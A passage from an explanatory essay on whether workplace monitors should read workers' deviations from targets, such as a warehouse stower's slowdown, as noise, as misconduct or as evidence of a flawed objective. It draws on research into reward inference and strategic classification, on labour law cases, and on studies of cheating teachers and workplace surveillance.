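| Regret when the robot lacked the feature | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Regret when the robot knew the feature | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Participants' reports of unintended learning | Better with estimated β (p = 0.0046) |
| Participants' reports that the robot did the task as they wanted | No significant difference (p = 0.348) |

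So the method prevented some harm when the robot's list was incomplete and caused no detectable loss when the list was complete. The robot was less likely to learn the wrong thing, but the last row shows that participants didn't find it significantly better at doing what they had asked.

### When the warning fails

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by the same group, extended the method to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

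When the researchers told people to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right answer with a high β. When they told people to keep it away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of the robot's candidates, β was correctly low for all of them. But when people started from a different position, some of their movements kept the cup away from both their bodies and the laptop. From one of these, the robot confidently inferred that the person was protecting the laptop.

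A monitor could make the same mistake with a stower who slows down to protect her shoulder. If slowing down also reduces her scanning errors, and the monitor's list of possible motives includes accuracy but not avoiding injury, it could infer with high confidence that she cares about accuracy. The company would get no warning of the error and might give her a better scanner.

People can also look noisy because of how a designer expressed a goal as a formula. Participants who wanted to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the ideal movement was to lower the cup to the table at once and keep it there. The participants' smooth, natural movements therefore looked like poor attempts, although the robot identified the goal after combining all 12 demonstrations.

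A missing objective can also have too little effect to lower β noticeably. If the stower is slow on 12 shifts out of 100, a β of 1 fits the total almost perfectly. Those 12 shifts might all be days of heavy stock, but the total alone wouldn't reveal that. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing objective can look like slight noise, especially when the list of candidates is so rich that one of them can explain almost anything. They suggest collecting more varied data, which in a warehouse would mean recording details such as the weight of the stock as well as more shifts.

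Even when the warning works, one serious limit on what a monitor can do with it is that the method responds mainly by learning less. The 2020 paper suggests that a robot could stop and ask for clarification when β is low under every candidate, but also that an assistive robot could discard the correction and carry on. Discarding a confusing push may be sensible for a robot carrying a cup, but a monitor that discards a confusing slowdown leaves the target unchanged, just as if it had dismissed the slowdown as noise from the start.

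The other limit is that a low β doesn't show whether the list of objectives or the model of the person is wrong. The stower may be protecting a sore shoulder, which isn't on the list, or she may be new and going to the wrong aisle because she has misunderstood the layout. Her behaviour could look equally random in either case, but the first calls for changing the target and the second for training. Somebody would have to ask her or watch her work to find out which.

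### How errors about the person become errors about the objective

No monitor will have a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model turn into large errors about what people want. Researchers have reached seemingly conflicting conclusions about this.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies when actions vary continuously, as a working pace does. No matter how small the error in the model of a person, the inferred reward function can be badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person for whom this happens by changing their behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

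Their optimistic result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once increasing a reward starts to make an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make the action more attractive again. Under this assumption, the expected error in the inferred reward has an upper limit proportional to the average error in the model of the person.

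They then checked whether the optimistic result held in practice. In simple navigation tasks, they simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model came closer to how these people played, the error in the inferred reward shrank. Better models of people should therefore help, at least in tasks like these.

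The smoothness assumption may be less likely to hold in the workplace. A stower on piece rates who wants to earn a fixed amount each day might speed up when the rate first rises, then slow down when it rises further, because by then she can reach that amount more easily. Slow work would become less attractive and then more attractive again, which the assumption rules out.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford proved that the noisy-rational model can identify the best course of action even if people's mistakes don't follow its formula, as long as people choose the best action more often than any other. This is reassuring for ordinary noise, but the condition fails if the stower with 70 slow shifts would rather work fast and stoppages keep preventing her.

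A monitor often needs to rank all the options correctly, not just find the best one, because it has to compare imperfect options, such as a slightly lower target and an extra break. The noisy-rational model can do this reliably even if β is wrong, but not if anything else is. None of the standard models can guarantee finding even the best action if the observer is wrong about how much people discount the future or about what their actions lead to. A stower may accept a lower bonus today to avoid an injury next year. An observer who assumes she cares mostly about today could conclude that she dislikes work.

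*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate, or in the model of what actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount rate to give nearly correct results. In the 2024 paper they also criticise how Hong and colleagues measured error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank every option in opposite orders. This happens, for example, if one gives a fast shift a value of +0.01, the other gives it −0.01, and both give a slow shift 0.

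These results are compatible. Skalse and Abate show what can go wrong in the worst case, not how often it happens, while Hong and colleagues show that inference can work well under stronger assumptions. One of those assumptions is that the data point to a single correct reward function. A monitor's builders can make this more plausible by allowing only a few candidate objectives, and Skalse and Abate agree that this can remove some of the worst cases. But a shorter list is also more likely to leave out the shoulder. Warehouse managers who want stable inferences about their workers' aims therefore have to know a good deal about those aims already.

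### Telling accidents from intentions

Some recent work tries to replace general-purpose noise with a specific account of why people make mistakes. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory, and estimates a person's memory limits from what they do. A stower who walks back to a shelf she has just left may have forgotten where an item was. This explanation is more useful than a low β because the warehouse could give her a better display. However, the method assumes that the person and the observer both know how the environment works, and Skalse and Abate's results suggest that inferences may be fragile when that assumption is false.

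Another approach is to stop specifying how people choose. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict rewards directly, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. It worked well on simulated robot tasks, even when the demonstrations were very poor. But the method needs training examples with known rewards, and the kind of behaviour must stay the same once the system is in use. A warehouse has millions of scans but almost no reliable records of what each stower was trying to achieve. A system trained only on ordinary weeks would also have no sound basis for interpreting a work to rule.

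*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies accidents between two parties who keep responding to each other. It uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper's version, chance sometimes flips a player's intended move, so a defection may be an accident. An algorithm that treats every move as intended retaliates too much. The paper's algorithm estimates the other player's hidden intention from the moves.

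How much forgiveness is justified depends on how common accidents are and how much trust there was beforehand. Suppose chance flips 10% of moves. After a single defection, accident is the likelier explanation only if the player was already more than 90% confident that the other player meant to cooperate. A manager who starts out 80% confident in a stower would therefore attribute the first bad shift to intent, while a manager with the same records but more than 90% confidence would forgive it.

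Estimating intentions helped against an opponent that copied the other player's last move, but the advantage disappeared by the time chance flipped 25% of moves. When both players used the method, it helped at 5%, but cooperation collapsed between 10% and 15%. Each player's accidents made the other more suspicious, and the resulting retaliation confirmed those suspicions.

Something similar could happen in a warehouse, because workers interpret management's actions too. A stower who gets a warning after her scanner fails may think the company is looking for an excuse to dismiss her, and stop doing the unpaid extra work that kept the aisle running. Her manager would then see a real drop in output that began with a scanner fault. Such accidents are probably harder to sort out in a warehouse than in the simulation, where players know the exact error rate and each error is independent. In a warehouse,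 one bad software update can give a whole shift false warnings on the same morning.

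## Reading resistance as misbehaviour

Some false records are deliberate. Anyone who fakes a GPS location to clock in from elsewhere, as some Amazon workers reportedly did, has to find an app, install it and switch it on. If an employer treated these records as noise, it would keep paying for hours that nobody worked.

An employer who wants to punish a deviation is relying on four premises:

1. The worker has a legitimate duty.
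2. The act breaches that duty.
3. The worker knows that it does.
4. A sanction, such as a warning or dismissal, would reduce the harm.

Faking a location seems to satisfy all four. People paid by the hour have a duty to report their hours honestly, a false location breaches that duty, and nobody fakes one by mistake. If the employer did nothing, more people would probably try it. Sometimes the victims are colleagues, since the picker who logs out to avoid a bad route leaves someone else to walk it, and that is hard to defend as a protest against the company.

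The stower whose rate has fallen to 240 is a harder case. The scan log is good evidence of how many items she scanned, but it doesn't show what her contract requires, what she intended or how she would react to a warning.

### Whether slow work breaches a duty

An employer pays for useful work, so a worker who sets out to make her work useless arguably isn't providing what she is paid for. The English Court of Appeal accepted a version of this argument in 1972, in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*. Railway unions had told their members to work to rule and to refuse overtime and shifts on Sundays and rest days. The members took some rules unreasonably literally, such as the one about making sure the engine was in order, and ignored another requiring them to make every effort to avoid delay.

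The court held that this work to rule breached the workers' contracts. Refusing the nine-hour shifts that the railway was entitled to roster was also a breach. But the workers could refuse Sundays and rest days, even to be obstructive, because they had never agreed to work them.

Lord Denning, the senior judge, gave two reasons why the work to rule was a breach. One was that workers must interpret rules reasonably, in line with past practice. The other was that workers may obey the rule book in good faith but not to cause chaos, because "what makes it wrong is the object with which it is done." Lord Justice Buckley relied instead on an implied duty to serve the employer faithfully. He added that this duty doesn't oblige anyone to work excess hours or under an unsafe system.

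Records could help a court or an employer apply Denning's test of reasonableness by showing, for example, that engine checks that usually take ten minutes suddenly take forty. But they can't establish motive. Suppose two drivers each spend forty minutes on a check, one because he has found a fault and the other because he wants to stop the trains. Their logs are identical, but on Denning's view only the second driver has broken his contract.

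A later ruling narrowed the duty. In 2002 the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from Bermuda, considered an overtime ban by dockworkers there. According to Thompsons' *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited [2002] IRLR 810*, a commentary by a law firm that acts for trade unions, the judges found that workers who perform their contractual duties in a deliberately obstructive way may be taking industrial action, but workers who refuse to do things outside the contract are not. Thompsons welcomed the decision but expected British courts to find reasons not to follow it, because the Bermudan union organised the overtime gangs and nobody had to work overtime until the union assigned them to a gang.

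An English court would ask what the stower agreed to before deciding whether 240 scans an hour was a breach. If untangling badly packed pallets was never part of her job and she stopped doing it, her output could fall without any breach. If she deliberately scanned slowly to disrupt the warehouse, she probably broke her contract even if it doesn't mention a scan rate.

### Slowdowns in American law

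In the United States, the main question is usually whether the National Labor Relations Act protects a worker from punishment. The Act covers employees who act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union. *NLRA and the Right to Strike*, a guide by the federal board that enforces the Act, gives the example of workers who walked out because their workplace was too cold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that their employer could not fire them for it.

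If they had stayed at their machines and worked at half speed, they would probably have lost that protection. *Partial Strikes and National Labor Policy* points out that the Act's definition of a strike includes "any concerted slowdown". But not every strike is protected. *The NLRB Confirms that Intermittent Strikes in Furtherance of the Same Goal*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, gives slowdowns as an example of a strike that loses protection because of how workers carry it out.

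An early case involved men who loaded lumber onto railway cars in pairs. Boggs, in *Elk Lumber Company*, explains that the company first paid them by the amount they loaded, and a pair could load two or three cars on a good day. It then changed how it paid them, just as improvements to the plant made faster loading possible. The men responded by loading less, and in 1950 the Board ruled that the company could dismiss them. The usual objection to a slowdown is that workers keep collecting wages while setting their own terms, whereas strikers give up their pay.

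This objection has some force, but it concerns how the loaders protested. They may still have had a good complaint about the new pay. If a monitor's builders treated "unprotected" as "unjustified", their monitor would ignore that complaint.

The law can also treat a union and its members differently. In 1956, during a dispute with the insurer Prudential, a union urged agents to stop writing new business, stop working scheduled hours and stop filing required reports, according to Time. In *Labor Board v. Insurance Agents* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that the union had not thereby refused to bargain in good faith, with three justices dissenting, as the law review note *Labor Law* records. But the ruling didn't give individual agents a right to keep their jobs while refusing part of the work.

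Two more recent decisions show that whether the law protects resistance at work depends on the details. In 2020 the Board found that Ohio Bell, a telephone company, had unlawfully warned employees who reported to work in street clothes to protest a shortage of uniforms. CalChamber's *Legality of Intermittent or Partial Strike* notes that the Board did not consider this a slowdown. But in May 2026 the Board upheld a decision that a GE Appliances worker's resistance to mandatory overtime was unprotected, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Appliances Legally Terminated Worker Opposing OT, NLRB Rules* (2026). A monitor that recorded only lost minutes could flag both cases in the same way, even though only the uniform protest was protected.

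### Wells Fargo and the fake keystrokes

The case for inferring knowledge is strongest when someone has built or bought a tool whose only purpose is to deceive. In May 2024 Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people from its wealth- and investment-management unit. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024) quotes the bank's regulatory filings, which describe simulated keyboard activity "creating impression of active work". The Irish Times (2024) reported that many of those dismissed had joined within the previous two years, but at least one had been there for more than seven.

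Devices that imitate activity became popular during the pandemic and cost less than $20, according to InvestmentNews. Someone who uses one to appear active almost certainly knows that the resulting record is false. An employer is entitled to object, especially in a regulated industry that depends on accurate records.

The harm is less clear. The filings, as quoted, describe a false appearance of work but no missed deadlines, neglected clients or other unfinished work. Someone might simulate keystrokes so they can sleep, or to avoid seeming idle while reading a long document on paper. Both would be falsifying a record, but only the first would be paid for sleeping. Somebody would have to examine the work itself to know how much the bank lost.

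### How two economists caught cheating teachers

The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt suspected that some teachers in Chicago's public schools were altering their pupils' answers on standardised tests. Their problem was harder because nobody had found a device or an app. From 1996, schools with low reading scores could be put on probation, and pupils in some grades needed a minimum score to move up a grade.

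In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for two signs of cheating in pupils' answers to every test question from 1993 to 2000. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and then rose unusually little, or fell, the next. Pupils normally keep much of what a good teacher has taught them, but gains that came from a teacher changing their answers don't carry over to the next year's test.

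The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, which they measured in four ways:

- a block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was very unlikely to arise by chance
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- very similar answers on a few questions but not on the rest
- pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong

In one suspect class, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. The class gained 1.7 grade levels that year, compared with an average of 0.9, and its scores fell the year after.

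Each sign can have an innocent cause. A talented teacher can produce a large gain, and pupils who spent a month on fractions may make the same mistakes on fraction questions. So Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classes would show both signs if nobody cheated, and counted the excess. In the simplest version of their model, the two signs are unrelated in honest classes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and 10% of honest ones show each sign. If nobody cheated, about ten classes would show both by chance. If 50 do, at least 40 probably involve cheating.

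The real analysis allowed for the two signs being related in honest classes. It found cheating in about 200 classrooms a year, or 4% to 5% of the sample. This is probably an underestimate, because the method can't detect subtler help such as giving students extra time. The method also missed many moderate cases when Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering answers themselves.

But an estimate of how many people cheat cannot prove that a particular person did. In the example, a class with both signs has about an 80% chance of having cheated, so if the school dismissed all 50 teachers, about ten would be innocent. A stricter cut-off would reduce false accusations but miss more cheating teachers.

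In some classes, nearly every pupil ended the test with the same string of letters, such as a long run of Bs, which suggests that teachers had filled in the blanks. Jacob and Levitt did not count this pattern, because there was no penalty for guessing and a teacher could say she had told pupils to finish with the same letter. A monitor's builders could likewise count only patterns that would be hard to explain innocently.

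In 2002 Chicago's schools tried the method. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports what happened when officials retested 117 classrooms under tighter control a few weeks after the first test. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale below.

| Why the classroom was retested | Average change in reading score |
|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | −16.2 |
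| Suspicious answers without large gains | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusation | −6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | Small increase |
| Chosen at random | −2.3 (reading and maths combined) |

Lack of effort is unlikely to explain most of the drop in scores. The staff told all the pupils that the retest would not affect them, but scores barely fell in the classes without suspicious answers. The difference between the two groups of classes was smaller in maths but still clear. Officials then opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

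The retest matters to the misbehaviour reading because it checked what the pupils knew, which was the result the schools cared about. It also cleared the teachers whose pupils had made large gains honestly. A warehouse could do something similar by recounting the shelves of stowers with suspicious scans, fast stowers with ordinary scans, and some stowers chosen at random. The recounts would be a much better basis for discipline than the scans alone, and would provide the kind of corroboration California's new law calls for.

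### Why tougher targets burden honest people

Investigating individuals is expensive, so an organisation might instead make its rule harder to game. Researchers call this approach strategic classification. An institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and people can spend effort or money to change the features it measures. The institution anticipates these changes when it chooses the rule.

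A person with features x chooses new features x′ to maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′). Here f(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts the person and 0 otherwise, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing from x to x′, relative to the value of being accepted.

Suppose a warehouse wants to pay a $40 bonus to stowers whose real rate is at least 280 scans an hour. Six stowers have real rates of 255, 265, 275, 285, 295 and 305, so the last three deserve the bonus. Each stower can inflate her recorded rate with tricks, but for every extra scan per hour, the trouble and risk are as bad to her as losing $2. She will therefore inflate her rate by up to 20 scans an hour to get the bonus.

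With a threshold of 280, the stowers at 265 and 275 both inflate their rates and get a bonus they don't deserve. The warehouse can stop them by raising the threshold to 300, which is too expensive for either to reach. But the stower at 285 now has to spend $30 to get a bonus she had already earned, and the one at 295 has to spend $10.

| Threshold | Undeserved bonuses | Average cost to the three deserving stowers |
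|---|---|---|
| 280 | 2 | $0 |
| 290 | 1 | $3.33 |
| 300 | 0 | $13.33 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the last column the social burden. It is the lowest cost at which each deserving person could be accepted, averaged across all deserving people. They proved that the pattern in the table holds generally if better-looking positions always cost more to reach. If an institution becomes more accurate than it would be with the best rule that ignores gaming, the social burden must rise.

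The burden is also heavier for people who find it harder to raise their score. If a sore shoulder doubles a stower's cost to $4 a scan, reaching the threshold from a real rate of 285 is no longer worthwhile, because she would spend $60 to win $40. Milli and colleagues show that when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, raising the threshold either widens the gap between their burdens or leaves it unchanged.

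A group can be worse off even if raising a score is no harder for its members than for anyone else. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the threshold to protect lenders from gaming therefore burdens creditworthy black borrowers more. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed how hard they were to raise, so the study is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

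An institution can still be justified in raising a threshold. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a point between ignoring gaming and eliminating it, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. They give the example of an aid organisation after a disaster. Undeserved claims use up scarce supplies, but the people who most need help may be the least able to meet a demanding test.

The model assumes that changing the score never changes whether a person deserves to be accepted, so it leaves out real improvement, which is important in workplaces. If the stower at 275 reaches 280 by working faster, the warehouse gains five properly stored items an hour and has no reason to stop her.

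### When people don't game as predicted

Milli and colleagues' model also assumes that people game exactly when it benefits them. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when this is false. It draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, to consider people who feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and exaggerate small probabilities.

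One possible result is over-defence, in which the institution guards against gaming that doesn't happen. Suppose the warehouse sets its threshold at 300, expecting everyone to inflate their rates, but the stowers are all honest. Only the one at 305 gets the bonus, and the warehouse wrongly denies it to two others. It makes as many mistakes as it did with the threshold of 280, but now honest workers miss out on the bonus because of them.

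The opposite error is under-defence, where people game more than the institution expected. If the stower at 275 dreads losing the bonus so much that $40 feels like $80, she will spend $50 to reach 300, so the higher threshold won't stop her.

The same aversion to losses could produce either error. A stower who sees the effort of gaming as the loss may give up when gaming would be worth the effort, while one who sees the missing bonus as the loss may game when it wouldn't be. Lv and colleagues built a method that accounts for these biases, and it performed well on synthetic and real-world data. To use it on stowers, a warehouse would need to know what they regard as normal, such as whether they see the bonus as a reward or as part of their wages.

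### Audits that keep effort up

Checking a few tasks can also discourage shirking, if the checks make effort worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies people who review an AI system's work, for example by correcting its labels on images. A lazy reviewer can approve everything, and her results will look excellent when the AI is usually right.

Paying reviewers for accuracy becomes very expensive when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks. Let the reviewer's effort, e, be her chance of catching an error, and suppose it costs her e²/2 dollars a task. If she earns R dollars for each correct result, her best choice is e = 0.01 × R, because her effort matters only when the AI is wrong. To get her to catch half of the errors, the employer has to pay $50 for each correct result. If the AI is wrong on only 0.1% of tasks, that rises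 to $500. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy can avoid this problem, even one that uses random spot checks.

Their solution is to plant errors. The employer makes the AI's answer wrong on a small share of tasks, tells reviewers the share but not which tasks, and pays a bonus for each planted error they catch. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of $10, the reviewer's best choice is e = 0.05 × 10, which is again a half. The bonus averages only 25 cents a task, and the incentive stays the same however good the AI becomes.

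A warehouse could adapt this by putting a few wrongly labelled items among the stock and rewarding stowers who notice them. Stowers couldn't earn this reward by scanning faster, as they can with a speed target. An honest worker who missed a planted item would also lose only a bonus, whereas she could lose her job over a false accusation.

However, the planted errors have to look natural, or people will learn to recognise them and relax the rest of the time. The calculation also assumes that reviewers respond rationally to a 5% chance of a bonus, which Lv and colleagues give good reasons to doubt. An employer would therefore have to check whether reviewers caught more of the AI's real errors as well as the planted ones.

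### Whether monitoring deters rule-breaking

The Chicago schools provide some of the best evidence that people cheat less when cheating is harder or less rewarding. Jacob and Levitt found less cheating in mixed-grade classrooms, where a teacher would have had to alter two different tests. They also found less in classes where more pupils' scores were excluded from the official results. After the stakes rose in 1996, cheating increased sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils but not in the others.

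This supports the idea behind deterrence but is weak evidence for punishment in particular. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which Chicago's schools had disciplined anyone for this kind of cheating. Classrooms differed in the difficulty of cheating and the reward for it, and an employer can change both without punishing anyone.

Monitoring can also make rule-breaking more likely. In *Stripped of Agency*, the management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees reported more theft, unapproved breaks, ignored instructions and deliberately slow work. The survey alone can't show that monitoring was the cause, since employers may monitor most closely where they already have problems.

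Thiel and colleagues ran an experiment with about 200 employees. They told half of them they would work under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. The people who expected surveillance were more likely to cheat. Their explanation is that monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct, because the responsibility seems to belong to whoever is watching. The effect was weaker among people who felt they were treated fairly. Participants had much less to lose than a job, so the experiment doesn't show that a credible threat of dismissal would fail to deter cheating.

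It may also matter whether the observer is a person or a machine. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with almost 1,200 participants in total. In two of them, people had to come up with ideas while either a human or an apparent AI system monitored them. Those who thought an AI was watching produced fewer ideas. After one experiment, more than 30% of them criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7% of those watched by a human.

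In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They expressed a greater intention to resist algorithmic surveillance than human surveillance, but less so when the algorithm's stated purpose was to help them improve rather than evaluate them. Intentions in an imagined job are weaker evidence than behaviour in a real one. But if real workers react the same way, a warehouse that responds to each suspicious week with closer automated monitoring could cause some of the misbehaviour it then detects.

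## Reading resistance as evidence of a flawed objective

A warehouse that answers every slow week with a warning may never find out whether 280 scans an hour was a sensible target. The stower handles the stock all day, so she may know something about the work that the managers who chose the target did not. The argument for treating her drop to 240 as evidence has three premises:

1. People know things about the work that the metric omits.
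2. Their deviations depend on those things.
3. The monitor can represent those things, because at least one objective on its list of candidates takes them into account.

If the premises are true, a deviation should raise the monitor's probability that its objective is wrong. How far it should rise depends on how much likelier the deviation is under a bad objective than under a good one. Suppose a monitor's builders think there is a 20% chance that the target is wrong because it ignores the weight of the stock. If the target is sound, they expect a stower to be slow on 10% of shifts, whatever the stock weighs. If it is wrong, they expect her to be slow on 60% of shifts with heavy stock and 10% of the others. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities after one slow shift:

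| Slow shift | Probability that the target is wrong |
|---|---|
| Light stock | 20% |
| Heavy stock | 60% |
| Heavy stock, if stowers would be slow on 40% of heavy shifts even under a sound target | 27% |
| Heavy stock, if the builders gave no chance to the idea that weight matters | 0% |

A slow shift with light stock doesn't change the probability, because it is equally likely either way. The 27% allows for stowers who shirk more when the work is harder. In the last row, the probability starts at zero, so no number of slow shifts can raise it.

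### What drivers, packers and judges know

Delivery drivers are a good example of people who know things that a plan leaves out. Amazon's drivers often depart from the routes its software computes, according to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022). *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) attributes such departures to factors that experienced drivers consider but that plans minimising time or distance tend to omit, such as good parking spots, petrol stations and narrow streets.

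In 2021 Amazon gave researchers real routes that experienced drivers had taken and challenged them to build software that would plan routes the same way. According to the challenge's website, understanding drivers' deviations from planned routes could make deliveries safer and more efficient, and drivers more satisfied. Amazon was therefore treating these deviations as information, although its French warehouse software flagged stowers for scanning too fast. Amazon assumed that experienced drivers' routes were worth copying, so the challenge is better evidence of what the company believed than of how often the drivers were right.

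*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined how packers departed from software instructions in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese retailer. The software, which prioritized filling boxes tightly, told packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Packers deviated on 5.8% of packages. Some knew of a better solution, while others found the instructions too complex to follow exactly or didn't want to follow them. Overall, the deviations made packing slower.

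The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, it cut switching from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%. So the company could learn from deviations even when the packer's own solution wasn't better. If packers regularly struggle to fit everything into the recommended box, the software isn't accounting for how hard the box is to pack.

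Evidence from American courts is much less favourable to human judgement. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to use more relevant private information and overreact less to striking events.

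The judges could all have known things that the algorithm didn't, but most of them evidently didn't make good use of any such knowledge when they overrode it. A monitor's builders therefore shouldn't weigh every worker's deviations equally. They could check whose past deviations led to better results. Unlike a judge, a stower risks a warning for deviating, so she probably has a reason to do it. However, the reason could be that she wants an easier shift, which gives the company little cause to change its objective.

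### The written objective as a clue

The packing researchers could adjust the software because they already suspected what it had left out, but the builders of a monitor may have no such suspicion. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should assume from the start that its written objective may be incomplete.

In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect it to meet lava, so she doesn't penalise lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally might drive straight into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function as an observation of what Alice wanted in the situations she considered. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that would produce good behaviour in those situations:

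P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the written reward and w\* is the true one, each expressed as a list of weights on features such as grass and distance. M̃ is the environment the designer had in mind. ξ is a route the robot might take there if it followed the written reward, φ(ξ) is the amount of each feature along that route, and E is the average over such routes. β is how good the designer is at writing rewards, just as it stood for a stower's reliability in the noisy-rational model. The robot then reasons backwards from the written reward to the true one:

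P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) × P(w\*)

Computing this exactly is usually impractical, because the robot would have to work out how it would have behaved under every reward Alice might have written. One of the researchers' shortcuts is for the robot to treat the behaviour her reward produces in training as if Alice had demonstrated it. The more the robot trusts her as a designer, the more of these imagined demonstrations it counts.

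Alice's training environment contains no lava, so her written reward is equally probable whether the true weight on lava is −50, 0 or +50. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to these three weights. It gains 20 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. A direct route takes six steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes ten steps.

| Route | Lava is −50 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +50 | Average |
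|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −36 | 14 | 64 | 14 |
| Detour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that maximised the average would still drive through the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour. The drawback is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in their example.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. The robot entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when it took the written reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava if Alice's reward used those measurements directly. It did worse if a classifier first sorted every square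 into dirt, grass or target, because the true reward was harder to infer from routes planned on the sorted terrain.

These experiments involved no human designers, so they can't show how well the formula describes the mistakes people make. The method also depends heavily on the third premise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it can't be expected to work unless the robot's candidates include something close to the true reward. A monitor that records only scans and minutes can't represent a penalty for heavy lifting, even if its builders make it very uncertain about how to weight scans and minutes.

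### What gaming adds to the designer's choice

Inverse reward design learns from the designer's choice of reward. Its formula doesn't include the people whose work a monitor measures, so the method would lead to the same conclusions about the warehouse's objective whether the stower scanned 300 items an hour or 240. But people who game a metric can produce situations the designer never considered.

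In one of the grid-world experiments, the robot had two sensors that always agreed about the terrain during training. In the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took its reward literally could mistake lava for the target if that reward relied on the wrong sensor. A robot using inverse reward design allowed for either sensor being the right one to trust, since Alice's reward was equally consistent with both, and headed for a target on which they agreed.

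Shelf scans and visits to shelves are like the two sensors. When Amazon's managers decided to count scans, a picker normally had to walk to a shelf to scan its barcode, so the decision doesn't show whether the managers cared about scans, visits or both. Once a picker prints the barcode and scans it somewhere else, a scan no longer requires a visit. A monitor using inverse reward design would then have a reason to treat it as uncertain whether the scan should be rewarded.

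What the managers wanted would still be unclear to the monitor. They might say that the scan is meant to prove someone was at the shelf, in which case the trick defeats its purpose. Or they might say they only need the right item to reach the customer, in which case the monitor could stop counting shelf scans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

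The monitor would also need information about which situations the designers had in mind. If nobody recorded that managers chose the target of 280 during a season of small, light items, the monitor has no particular basis for treating the target as doubtful when the heavy stock arrives.

### Treating a slowdown as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a way to learn from the workers as well. It treats almost anything a person does as a choice that is approximately rational given what the person wants. Such choices include writing a reward function, pushing a robot away and switching it off.

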